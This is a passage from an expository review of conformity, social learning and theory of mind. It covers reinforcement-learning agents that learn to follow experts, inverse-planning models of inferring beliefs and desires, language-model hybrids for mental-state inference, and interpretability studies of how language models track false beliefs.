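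Conformity bias is a tendency to follow the majority or, in the strict sense, to copy the majority more often than its share of the group. If N people choose one option and M choose another, a common formula for the probability of choosing the first is Nᶿ / (Nᶿ + Mᶿ). Suppose three colleagues use white mugs and one uses a green mug. With θ at 1, a newcomer picks white with probability 0.75, which equals the share of colleagues who use white. With θ at 2, the probability is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9.

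Agreement might be pleasant in itself, in which case it would act as a reward, or people might copy without finding agreement pleasant. Mauter and Liljeholm (2026), in *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity*, compared these explanations in two online studies with 359 people. Groups of three gambled on pairs of shapes, and after each choice everyone saw both payoffs and what the other two had picked. The others' choices therefore revealed nothing further about the money. In the social-reward model, agreement c adds to the payment m inside a single prediction error:

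V ← V + α(m + γc − V)

In the imitation model, payment and agreement have separate prediction errors:

V ← V + α(m − V_m) + β(c − V_c)

V_m and V_c are the separate predictions for money and for other people's choices, γ is how much agreement is worth to the player, and β is now a learning rate for copying. Both models predict that people will stick with a losing shape more often if everyone had chosen it. Participants did so, though the effect was small. To tell the models apart, the researchers gave the screen a different background colour for each kind of outcome. If agreement produces a general feeling of reward, as money does, people should come to like the colours shown with it. In the first study (120 participants), people came to like the colours shown with winning money, but not those shown with agreement. The imitation model also fitted their choices better.

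This finding is compatible with value shaping, which requires only that another person's choice raises an option's value, with or without pleasure. It seems to conflict with the idea that other people's choices act as a reward, but the background-colour test was not very sensitive. Even money changed the ratings only slightly, so the test could have missed a weaker reward from agreement.

### Artificial agents that learn to follow

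All these models have a built-in rule for using what others do. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) asked whether agents could discover such a rule themselves. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from reward which actions to take. In their Goal Cycle game, an agent must visit three identical-looking goal tiles on a grid in a hidden order. It earns 1 point for the first tile and for each correct one after that, and loses 1.5 for a mistake. Experts play in the same grid, but a novice gets no reward for copying them.

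Novices with an ordinary learning algorithm ignored the experts. In every run they stopped after one tile and scored at most 1 point. The training rule explains why such agents can watch an expert and learn nothing:

Δθ ∝ Σ Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here Δθ is the change in the network's weights, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the network gave to the action taken at time t, and Rₜ is the reward that followed. Suppose an expert opens a door that the novice has never got through. If the novice earns no reward in that round, every Rₜ is 0, so its weights don't change.

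The researchers then also trained the network to predict the next image. An expert's movements are part of that image, so the network can learn from mispredicting them even when there is no reward. Most novices trained this way ended up scoring higher than the experts. They waited while an expert found the order by making mistakes that lowered its score, and then followed the expert. They also did better than agents trained alone, or trained directly to imitate, in a four-goal game and in mazes with unfamiliar experts.

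Agents that always trained with experts eventually stopped exploring when they were alone. Agents that trained alone 75 per cent of the time and with experts for the rest kept exploring, and they did better alone than agents that had only ever trained alone. Agents came to rely on the experts only when mistakes were penalised. Each player's colour also shifted from red to blue as it earned points, which helped agents choose whom to follow. This is an unusually reliable form of prestige. People in an office have no such display, and Ndousse and colleagues leave open how an agent would judge expertise without one.

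Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, moved the game to a three-dimensional world with rough ground and obstacles. They wanted an agent that could watch a demonstration once and carry on after the demonstrator had left. They measured this with

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ (A_half − A_solo) / E

where E is the expert's score and the A terms are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, absent throughout, or present for the first half only. If an expert scores 20, an agent that follows perfectly but forgets at once scores 20, 0 and 10, which gives a CT of 0.75. One that also remembers scores 20, 0 and 20, which gives 1.

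The agent scored nothing if it trained without a memory, an expert, or an extra task of predicting where the other player was. The expert also had to come and go during training. For complex worlds, the researchers had to make the training worlds harder as the agent improved. The trained agent could follow a human player and kept performing well for some time after a demonstrator left. In 1,000 tests with two equally good routes, every circuit it completed went in the direction it had seen.

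The agent also copied wrong routes and kept following them after the demonstrator had gone. It had trained only with near-perfect experts, so it had no chance to learn that a demonstrator could be wrong. The researchers suggest training with a mixture of good and bad demonstrators. Their tests don't show whether the agent remembers a path through space or the order of the goals. Moving the goals as the expert left would distinguish the two possibilities, much as making a slot machine unavailable distinguished imitation from emulation in people.

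The agent can learn a new route from one demonstration, an ability it acquired through long training in simulated worlds with a reliable score. Learning from so few examples looks promising for an office where frowns are rare, though a person joining an office has a very different history from the agent's.

### Special machinery or ordinary learning?

People might have evolved mechanisms specifically for learning from others, or they might apply their ordinary learning mechanisms to social information. Renner, Xie and colleagues (2023) contrast two hypotheses about imitation in *Are there dedicated neural mechanisms for imitation?*. The mirror neuron hypothesis predicts frontal and parietal brain activity specific to imitation, while the hypothesis they call "grist and mills" predicts the same activity for imitation as for matching actions that do not involve copying. Heyes takes the general-purpose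 view of social learning as a whole, arguing that it is social mainly in its input, such as what catches an animal's attention, rather than in the learning process.

The general-purpose view is supported by some brain evidence and by the mathematics, since a vicarious prediction error has the same form as an ordinary one. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* cites a meta-analysis in which the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked prediction errors about reward whether the reward went to oneself or to someone else. Damage to this region also impairs learning from observed outcomes (*Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Learning from Observed Outcomes*). However, the location varies between studies. *Observational reinforcement learning in children and young adults* found signals of this kind in dorsomedial and dorsolateral prefrontal areas,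 with a stronger link in adults than in children.

The slot-machine studies partly support both sides. The right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex tracked the reliability of emulation, and in an earlier experiment with no partner to watch, the same region had tracked the reliability of model-free and model-based learning. The temporoparietal junction had not appeared in that earlier experiment's results, and Charpentier and colleagues suggest that it contributes the inference about the partner's goal. But a separate location is weak evidence for a separate algorithm, because the brain could run the same computation in two places on different information.

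Artificial agents show that social learning can require little special machinery. In the grid game, the network only had to predict the whole image, and nobody told it which parts were other agents. In the three-dimensional world, the network had to practise locating the other player. Bhoopchand and colleagues compare this to human infants' attention to the movements of living things, and they call the finished skill a "cognitive gadget", meaning one that an individual builds through learning. This closely fits Heyes's position, since the skill came from a small built-in bias in attention and ordinary reward learning. A genome could encode a bias of about that size. But the agents show only that social learning can develop this way, and they learned through backpropagation, with far more practice than an infant gets.

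## How can an agent work out what others believe and want?

People act on beliefs and desires together, so an observer can't infer what someone wants from an action without also considering what that person believes. A colleague who opens an empty cupboard may want what used to be in it, believing it is still there. A newcomer who emulates him has to work out his goal first, and she will get it wrong if she overlooks his mistaken belief.

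Inverse planning is the best-developed computational account of how to infer what others believe and want. The observer starts with a model of how a roughly rational agent would act given each possible combination of beliefs and desires, then uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations best explain what the agent did. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare this to vision, which has to work back from an image to a scene, the reverse of what computer graphics does.

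### Planning in reverse

The simplest version assumes that the agent knows everything relevant, so that only the goal is unknown:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each result by the sum over all goals turns the results into probabilities. The first term on the right comes from planning. For each goal, the observer works out how much effort it would take to reach it through each available action, for example how far the agent would still have to walk. The softmax rule then makes actions that require less effort more probable, and a lower β allows for more detours. The observer can therefore predict behaviour in a building she has never seen anyone walk through.

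Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, added what the agent sees and believes. For a single action, their formula amounts to

P(B₀, B₁, D, O, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | O, B₀) × P(O | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

S is the situation, O is what the agent sees in it, B₀ and B₁ are the agent's beliefs before and after looking, D is its desires and A is its action. The last term is the observer's prior. The other three terms, from right to left, represent perception (the agent sees whatever is in its line of sight), belief updating and planning.

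Suppose someone swapped the tea and coffee between their cupboards while Ben was out. The probability that he doesn't know is 0.9, and he is equally likely to want either drink. With probability 0.9, he goes to the cupboard where he thinks his drink is. He now walks to the cupboard that used to hold coffee.

| Ben wants | Knows of the swap | Probability before | Chance of this walk | Product | Probability after |
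|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | no | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.81 |
| coffee | yes | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| tea | no | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| tea | yes | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.09 |

The products add up to 0.5, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The probability that Ben wants coffee is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. An observer who ignored his beliefs would see him heading for the tea and assign probability 0.9 to his wanting tea.

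The walk alone doesn't change the probability that Ben is unaware of the swap, since the two "no" rows still add up to 0.9. But suppose he opens the door, sees the tea and crosses to the other cupboard. He would do that with probability 0.9 if he wanted coffee and 0.1 if he wanted tea. The probability that he wants coffee rises to about 0.98, and so does the probability that he hadn't known about the swap. The second action changes the observer's view of what Ben believed before the first one.

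### Comparison with human judgments

In the 2009 study, 16 people watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked goals. The animation paused at various points so they could rate how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. If the dot went around the wall when the gap offered a shorter way to goal B, people rated B as less likely. The same path did not lower their rating of B when the wall was solid.

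One inverse planning model allowed goals to change occasionally, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear match. But a crude rule based only on the dot's latest move reached 0.96. Their predictions differed on a small set of trials in which the latest moves suited goals A and B equally but the dot had earlier ignored the gap. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B in these trials, as inverse planning predicts, while the crude rule predicted about equal ratings. These few trials are better evidence for inverse planning than the 0.97 correlation.

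The 2017 experiments also tested how people infer beliefs. In one scenario, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People infer that he most wanted Mexican food and had thought the Mexican truck might be around the corner. They could not have inferred this from a rule about moving towards visible objects, because the Mexican truck never appears in the scene.

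Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenarios. In a second experiment, 176 people watched someone search for a favourite food cart and had to infer the locations of three carts that only the searcher could see. Baker and colleagues compared the full model with two versions that each lacked a component, and with a weighted sum of motion cues such as movement towards a truck. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings.

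| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the facts | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing false beliefs from the model made it worse at predicting desires too, which suggests that people infer the two together. The motion cues matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model did, but they needed 10 fitted weights in the first experiment and a new set of 48 in the second. The full model carried over to the second task without being designed for it.

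The fit is less detailed than these numbers suggest, because people's desire ratings differed mainly between seven broad types of scenario, and the model did not predict the remaining differences within each type. The researchers also left out five scenarios in which the agent's path made no sense for a rational agent. A model that fits average ratings may not describe any one person, since some participants could have used shortcuts that cancelled out in the average.

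### When the other person is reasoning too

The student in these scenarios doesn't know that anyone is watching, but colleagues know they are being watched and care what others think of them. Ben might leave the last of the coffee because he expects the newcomer to think him greedy if he takes it. To understand why he left it, the newcomer has to represent Ben's model of her.

Formal models usually sort agents into levels. A level-0 agent reasons only about the world. A level-1 agent also reasons about the beliefs and goals of a level-0 agent, as the observer of the food trucks does, and each higher level adds another layer of this reasoning. Each layer multiplies the number of planning problems to solve, as the simulations in the section on biological plausibility showed.

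People also find these higher levels hard, according to studies that Langley and colleagues review. Yet some ordinary behavior depends on them. Cushman's example is the silent treatment, which works as a sanction only if the other person understands that the silence is deliberate, so whoever uses it must anticipate how the other person will interpret it. Good teachers similarly choose examples by considering what a learner will think the teacher meant. An agent could probably manage most of this with one or two levels.

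Some social goals, such as helping or hindering, refer to another agent's goal without deep recursion. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to observers who must judge whether one agent is helping another up a hill or getting in its way. The observer has to infer what the climber wants before inferring what the other agent wants for it.

### Learned prediction and simulation

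An observer could also learn to predict people without starting from a theory of rational action. In 2018 Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues built ToMnet, a neural network trained on the behaviour of many artificial agents in small grid worlds. The agents were of several kinds and had different preferences. One part of ToMnet condensed an agent's past behaviour into a list of numbers, another did the same for its moves so far in the current episode, and a third used both to predict what it would do next. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) recount in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* that the trained network could predict an unfamiliar agent's behaviour from only a few of its actions.

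This approach moves most of the computation into training, so each prediction is fast. But nobody specifies what the network should represent, so it may learn a shortcut that works for the agents it trained on and fails for others, much as some children seem to pass the two-box test without tracking what Maxi believes. Inverse planning, by contrast, needs little data but a lot of computation for each judgment. Baker and colleagues suggest combining the two by training a network to predict the results of inverse planning.

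According to the simulation account, people understand others by using their own decision-making. To predict what Ben will do, the newcomer sets aside what she knows about the swap, imagines wanting coffee, and notes which cupboard she would go to. According to the rival view, theory-theory, she relies on general knowledge of how beliefs and desires cause actions.

Inverse planning is compatible with both. It needs the probability of an action given a belief and a desire, which the observer could get from her own planning or from a separate body of knowledge. The 2009 maze study favours the first option and proposes that the process people use for model-based planning can also run in reverse. Simulation alone would not be enough. By simulating, the newcomer can work out what she would do if she wanted coffee, but she still has to compare that with the other possibilities.

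The two accounts predict different errors. If the newcomer uses her own decision system, her own habits should bias her predictions, so that someone who always checks both cupboards would expect Ben to do so too. Evidence about self-understanding is harder to interpret. Langley and colleagues describe an experiment in which children chose one of six targets and fired a toy gun, while the experimenter secretly controlled which target it hit. Typical four-year-olds could still say which target they had meant to hit, while autistic children named the one that was hit. Simulation would predict that trouble with one's own intentions accompanies trouble with other people's, but so would a single theory of minds that people apply to themselves and others.

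### Where the hypotheses come from

Baker and colleagues gave their model the trucks, the parking spaces and a grid of possible desires. An agent watching Ben in a real kitchen has no such list, and Ben may be looking for biscuits or checking whether somebody has cleaned the shelf. The need to supply the possibilities in advance is a serious objection to inverse planning as a design for artificial agents. Recent hybrids address it by using a language model to generate the hypotheses.

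Gelpí and colleagues divide the inference into four steps. A language model lists possible preferences, such as "likes Japanese food best, then Chinese". For each one, it estimates how likely an agent with that preference would be to take each available action. The program observes the real action, and ordinary code applies Bayes' rule to update the probability of each preference. In one test, an agent walked far enough to see that a Japanese restaurant was closed and then turned back to eat Chinese food. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, gave the right order of preferences a probability of 1.2 per cent when asked directly, and 11.9 per cent when told to reason step by step. The four-step method, using the same model, gave it 48.4 per cent, with the rest spread over 19 other hypotheses. Over ten such journeys, the method's answers correlated at 0.94 with those of an ideal Bayesian observer.

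The hybrid did less well on a harder test, in which someone searches a flat for an object and the solver must identify the object. It was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for GPT-4 alone and 74 per cent for people. But when the searcher had a false belief, the hybrid was right only 46.6 per cent of the time, hardly better than GPT-4's 42.7 and far below people's 76.7. The right procedure for weighing hypotheses doesn't help much if the language model misjudges what someone with a false belief would do.

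Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, address this weakness by keeping a separate record of what each character has seen, heard and done. They tested their system on 50 stories in which an object could move while a character wasn't looking. After an unseen move, the system answered questions about the character's belief correctly 99 per cent of the time with the separate records, but only 22 per cent without them. Both versions always tracked the object's real location correctly, so the errors came from attributing the system's own information to the character. However, the test supplied an orderly list of events, while an agent in a kitchen would have to work out for itself who had seen what.

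A further difficulty is deciding which mental states matter at all. *AutoToM*, a system by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, starts with as few as it can and scores each version of its model by

U = −H − αn

where H is the uncertainty of the answer, n is the number of mental variables and α is a small charge for each one. In one story, a monkey damages a florist's roses without her noticing, and she begins to arrange them in a bouquet. With only the situation, her observation and her belief in the model, the system is evenly split on whether she thinks they are fresh. It then adds her goal and her action, because nobody would knowingly make an anniversary bouquet from damaged roses. Over five sets of theory-of-mind questions, the system averaged 80.9 per cent, against 63.4 per cent for GPT-4o alone. Newer language models may have narrowed that gap.

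Engineers have begun to use the same scheme in robots. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a person build something together, but each sees it from a different side. The robot predicts what the person would do under each candidate goal, compares these predictions with what the person did, and uses the resulting probabilities to plan its actions and conversation.

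The hybrids sample their hypotheses instead of using a hand-built list, so they can miss the true one. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the hypotheses on the list. If biscuits aren't on it, the system may become confident that Ben wants coffee simply because tea fits worse. Gelpí and colleagues also warn that a language model may propose stereotyped explanations of people's behaviour, which the mathematics would then make look rational.

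### Cost and rationality

Intractability remains a problem even with a good list of hypotheses. One 2025 hybrid, *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly*, goes through every combination of goal, reward, cost and initial belief. Ten options for each would give 10,000 hypotheses to update after every action. Baker and colleagues can leave the exact procedure open because their theory is at Marr's computational level, but they suggest one that would take less computation, in which an observer guesses the beliefs, infers the desires from them, and then uses the desires to revise the beliefs.

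Another approximation tracks only a few hypotheses and revises or replaces those that fit badly. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) uses it to model how people learn rules in general, with a language model proposing the hypotheses. The paper compares these proposals to fast human associations, which slower probabilistic reasoning then checks. A brain could more plausibly work this way than by exact inference, although the language model needed far more text than a person encounters.

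Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, question whether observers need beliefs and desires at all in routine situations. A driver who sees someone step onto a crossing can predict the next few seconds without knowing where the person is going. Their system has a language model write short programs that would produce the observed behaviour, such as "if the kettle is empty, fill it", and weighs them by

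P(program | history) ∝ P(program) × Π P(action | observation, program)

where Π means multiplying over all the actions seen so far. Shorter programs start with a higher probability, and a small allowance for error keeps one odd action from ruling a program out. The system predicted up to 50 per cent more accurately than its rivals, including *AutoToM*, and it matched people at predicting other people's moves in a grid world. Part of the advantage may come from the test, since many of the simulated agents were themselves following short programs. A script also says little about the unusual case. "Ben goes to the left cupboard for coffee" predicts his first walk after the swap, but without his belief it can't explain why he looks surprised.

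Critics also object to the assumption of rationality, because psychologists have repeatedly shown that people don't maximise expected utility. The softmax rule allows for random lapses but not systematic ones. Baker and colleagues reply that the theory describes what observers assume, and observers may assume people are more rational than they really are. They suggest this is why demonstrations of human irrationality are so surprising. They add that walking to food is an old and simple problem, which people may in fact solve efficiently.

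That argument defends inverse planning as a theory of human judgment, but an artificial agent needs to judge people correctly even where human observers make mistakes. Suppose Ben heard about the swap but walks to the old coffee cupboard out of habit. An observer who assumes that he is planning will probably conclude that nobody told him, and may tell him again. She could avoid this mistake if her hypotheses included habit, and the programs of Jha and colleagues are one way to include it.

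### Evidence from the brain

If people carry out such inferences, quantities from the models should help to explain brain activity. Hampton, Bossaerts and O'Doherty (2008), in *Neural correlates of mentalizing-related computations during strategic interactions in humans*, scanned people playing a game between an employer and a worker. The employer prefers not to inspect a worker who is working, and the worker prefers to shirk when not inspected, so each has to anticipate the other. A player could repeat choices that had been rewarded, track how often the opponent made each choice, or track this while also accounting for how the player's own choices affect the opponent's strategy.

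The third model, which uses a modest form of recursion, fitted people's choices best. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex followed the expected rewards in this model more closely than those in the simpler ones. Activity in the superior temporal sulcus followed the corrections that players made to their estimates of their own influence. These findings are more specific than showing that a region is active when people think about others, because activity varied with quantities in a particular algorithm. They also suggest how people could avoid the computation that full recursion requires, since the model adds one correction to an ordinary update instead of solving a new set of planning problems.

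The signal found in the temporoparietal junction in the slot-machine studies supports the same conclusion. Researchers have separately tested whether that region responds to beliefs in particular by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about out-of-date photographs.

All of this evidence is correlational and comes from games with a few options. It supports the claim that people keep and update estimates of what others want and will do, but it doesn't show that they compute a full set of probabilities by Bayes' rule. People who kept one or two guesses and corrected them might produce much the same brain signals.

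## How do language models solve belief tasks?

Brain scans show which quantities accompany a judgment about someone else's mind. In a language model, researchers can also change the network's activity and see whether the answer changes. They have done this mainly with false-belief tasks, which models began to pass before anyone knew how.

### From early passes to near-perfect scores

Michal Kosinski had a research assistant who did not know his hypothesis write forty new false-belief stories, because published ones may be in a model's training text. GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models*. Tomer Ullman (2023) then showed that a small change to a story could make a model fail. In a standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent,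 GPT-3.5, which had passed the original, often still answered as if the character believed the label. Pi and colleagues (2025) later traced many of these errors to poor reasoning about transparent bags rather than about beliefs, because many disappeared when the story stated what the character could see.

Newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave several of them Sally-Anne stories, including some about what one character thinks another believes. GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 answered all of these correctly and for the right reasons. The researchers also wrote new alterations in Ullman's style, and the models passed most of them but nearly always failed two kinds. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and while he is out Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude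 called this a classic false-belief task and predicted that Adu would look on the chest, but Adu would see the flower as he came in. Claude did better on the alterations with its written reasoning switched on. De Haan and colleagues conclude that this reasoning helps models find the right solution more reliably but doesn't give them a new way of thinking about minds.

People who know where an object is tend to overestimate how likely others are to look there. GPT-5 showed no such bias in an experiment published in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It gave a probability of about 100 per cent that a character would look for an object where they had left it, while the older GPT-4o gave between 43 and 77 per cent, depending on the condition.

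Models differ more on tasks that require them to use beliefs than on tasks that only require them to report beliefs. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan actions that would give someone a particular belief. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 48 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1 about 36 per cent. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used the employer-worker game from the previous section. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 earned far less, but caught up when prompted to predict the opponent's move before choosing its own. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to the opponent and outscored people.

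Stronger models have since replaced all of these. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out how a model gets such scores.

### Reading and changing a network's activity

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer adds something to the list, so later layers can use what earlier ones worked out. Components called attention heads move information from one token to another. Each head computes a query for the current token, which amounts to a description of what to look for, and a key for every token so far, which describes what that token offers. The share of attention that token i gives to token j is

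wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

leaving out a scaling constant. The product q · k is large when the query and the key match. The head then copies information from the other tokens in these proportions. In "Ben filled the mug because he was thirsty", for example, a head might have a query at "he" that matches the key at "Ben". At the end, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A lead of 2 logits makes one token about seven times as probable as another.

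Probing means training a simple classifier to read information off a model's internal activity. In 2024 Zhu and colleagues found that simple probes could read off the beliefs of different agents in a story, and that altering that activity changed the model's performance. In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) used a related method, inserting the activity from one layer into a second copy of the model and asking that copy about the speakers' beliefs, desires and intentions. In two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, this worked best with early layers. But activity in early layers is still close to the original text, so the second copy, rather than the early layers, could have done the inference.

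A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use, so researchers use activation patching to test directly whether the model uses it. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and copy the activity of one component from the first run into the second. If the answer changes as predicted, that component carries information that affects the answer.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used patching to study simple stories in which two characters each fill a container. In one example, Bob pours beer, Carla pours coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes is in her container. A second story reverses the order of the characters and uses new drinks, so the right answer is tea, the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied activity at the last token from the second story into the first. Copying it from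 after layer 56 of Llama-3-70B changed the answer from coffee to tea. Copying it from layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to beer, which was wrong for both stories. The copied activity must have represented something like "the first drink", which was beer in the first story.

Prakash and colleagues describe a process they call a lookback. As the model reads a story, it labels each character, object and drink by order of appearance. It stores these labels together at the drink's token, where they serve as an address. The question produces a matching pointer, which attention uses to find the address and fetch the drink. If the story says that Bob can watch Carla, the model marks that sentence and later uses the mark in another lookback to add Carla's actions to what Bob knows.

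### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Looking up a stored value by its address is useful for many tasks besides tracking beliefs. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) therefore examines whether models have separate mechanisms for reasoning about other minds. It mainly studies Qwen2.5-14B, which has 1,920 attention heads in 48 layers, and repeats some of the tests on Gemma-2-27B.

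In one story, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives on before Bob moves the truck to Juniper Lane. In the matching story, she sees him move it. A second pair replaces Alice's belief with a photograph taken either before or after the move. This pair adapts the control that Zaitchik devised for children. A third pair uses Python lists. After `b = a.copy()`, `b` is a separate list and keeps its old contents when `a` changes. After `b = a`, `b` is another name for the same list, so it changes too.

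Some pairs of prompts differed in whether the belief, photograph or list was out of date but had the same correct answer. Others had different answers but were both out of date or both current, and a third group differed in both respects. The researchers patched one head at a time at the last token and measured

s = (L′_c − L′_t) − (L_c − L_t)

where L_t is the logit of the answer that was correct before patching, L_c is that of the answer the patch should favour, and the dash marks the values after patching. If Elm Avenue led Juniper Lane by 4 logits before the patch and by 1 afterwards, the head scored 3.

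Two largely separate groups of attention heads affected Qwen's answers in the belief stories. Divergence heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35, signalled whether Alice's belief differed from reality. Retrieval heads, mostly in layers 36 to 46, fetched the answer. Across all 1,920 heads, divergence and retrieval scores correlated at only 0.21. When a pair of prompts differed in both respects, the sum of these two scores correlated at 0.98 with the heads' scores for that pair, compared with 0.81 and 0.72 for the two scores individually. In Gemma, the correlation for the sum was 0.99.

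Mostly the same heads handled photographs and code. The table gives the correlations between Qwen's scores in different tasks, with negative scores set to zero.

| Tasks compared | Divergence | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and photograph | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Belief and code | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Photograph and code | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The same heads could still do different things in different tasks, so the researchers also steered them. For each of 22 divergence heads, they took the average difference in activity between out-of-date and current prompts in one task, and added it to that head while the model answered prompts from the same task or a different one. On belief stories, differences taken from those same stories shifted the answer by 20.9 logits more than random changes of the same size did. Differences from photographs shifted it by 23.2, and those from code by 15.6. When they shuffled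 the differences among the heads, the effect was never more than 1 logit.

Transfer from beliefs to the other tasks was weaker. Differences taken from beliefs had 68 per cent of the effect on photograph prompts that differences taken from photographs had, and 36 per cent of the effect on code prompts that differences taken from code had. The tasks therefore share a signal, and a memorised Sally-Anne plot could hardly explain the overlap with Python. Each task may also use something specific to it.

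In the stories, the outdated answer was always the place mentioned first, so the divergence heads might simply have made the model choose the first place. The code prompts could test this, and the heads' activity in them followed whether a list was a copy much more closely than it followed position. In a second set of code prompts, some questions asked about an element that was the same in the copy and the original. The heads' activity still reflected whether the list was a copy, but it followed the position of the element in question more closely. The researchers therefore patched the heads between prompts with answers in the same position, and the patches still shifted the model's preference as predicted, so position can't be the whole explanation. The signal seems to concern the whole list more than the particular value. If the same is true of beliefs, the heads would signal that Ben's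 view of the kitchen was out of date once someone moved the tea, even when the question was about coffee that hadn't moved. The belief stories can't test this because only one thing changes in each.

Sahin and colleagues also changed the divergence signal just before the retrieval heads, which shifted those heads' attention between the old and new locations but changed the answers less. Adding the false-belief signal to true-belief stories lowered accuracy from 92.9 to 64.4 per cent, but removing it from false-belief stories lowered accuracy only from 96.9 to 94.2 per cent. The signal helps direct retrieval, but other routes must also carry the information.

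Sahin and colleagues patched individual attention heads only at the last token. By then the model had already processed whether Alice saw the truck move, and it may have used a separate mechanism to compute what that implied for her belief. They acknowledge that they have not ruled out belief-specific circuits.

### A shared place for values

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied an even simpler case: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They searched models from three families, with 7 and 14 billion weights, for small parts of each model's activity that controlled its answers.

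One part, the value slot, held the colour. Training on belief questions located this slot, but swapping its contents changed answers about reality nearly as well, with 87 to 95 per cent of the maximum possible effect. A probe on the activity at the colour word distinguished sentences about Anna's belief from sentences about reality with perfect accuracy, but the part that controlled the colour did not use this information to keep belief and reality apart.

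A different part of the model, which Steele and colleagues call a router, selected which colour to report when the question came. They copied the router's activity from a prompt about another object in another colour into the original prompt. The answer switched between the colour Anna believed the object to be and its real colour, but never became the colour in the other prompt, so the router carried a choice between belief and reality rather than a colour. The routers for belief and reality were largely separate. Removing the belief router from one model reduced its accuracy on belief questions from 96 per cent to zero.

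The router resembles the divergence signal, since both affect which stored value the model uses without containing that value. Steele and colleagues report in a companion paper that the same arrangement handles fiction, counterfactuals and statements about other times, which also suggests a mechanism that isn't specific to beliefs. All three patching studies included some version of Qwen2.5-14B, so they may well describe parts of the same process. But a router that separates belief from reality is not necessarily the same as a signal that a belief is out of date, and Steele and colleagues say that further tests are needed to relate their router to the pointers in lookbacks.

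Steele and colleagues also found that a belief can reach the slot either because the text states it or because the model infers it from what the character saw. Changing which of two painters the character watched changed the inferred belief in about 99 per cent of cases but hardly affected stated beliefs. They did not locate the circuit that makes this inference. If language models have special machinery for reasoning about minds, that circuit would be a good place to look for it.

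*Mechanist* (2026) reports that "belief heads" form in the Pythia models during training, as the models develop the ability to answer belief questions. Despite their name, these heads may not be specific to beliefs, since they might matter just as much for questions about what an outdated photograph shows.

### How much can text alone teach?

A model trained to predict text could learn these mechanisms because they help predict many kinds of text, including stories and program code. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested how much of human performance such training can explain. They gave 192 short passages to 41 models with public weights and compared the probabilities the models assigned to each location as the next word. The passages varied in which location they mentioned first and which they mentioned last, so a model could not succeed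 by always choosing the most recent one.

Only 14 of the models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the object move. The best models were right 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82.7 per cent for 613 people. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. But no model's probabilities fully accounted for how the character's knowledge affected people's answers.

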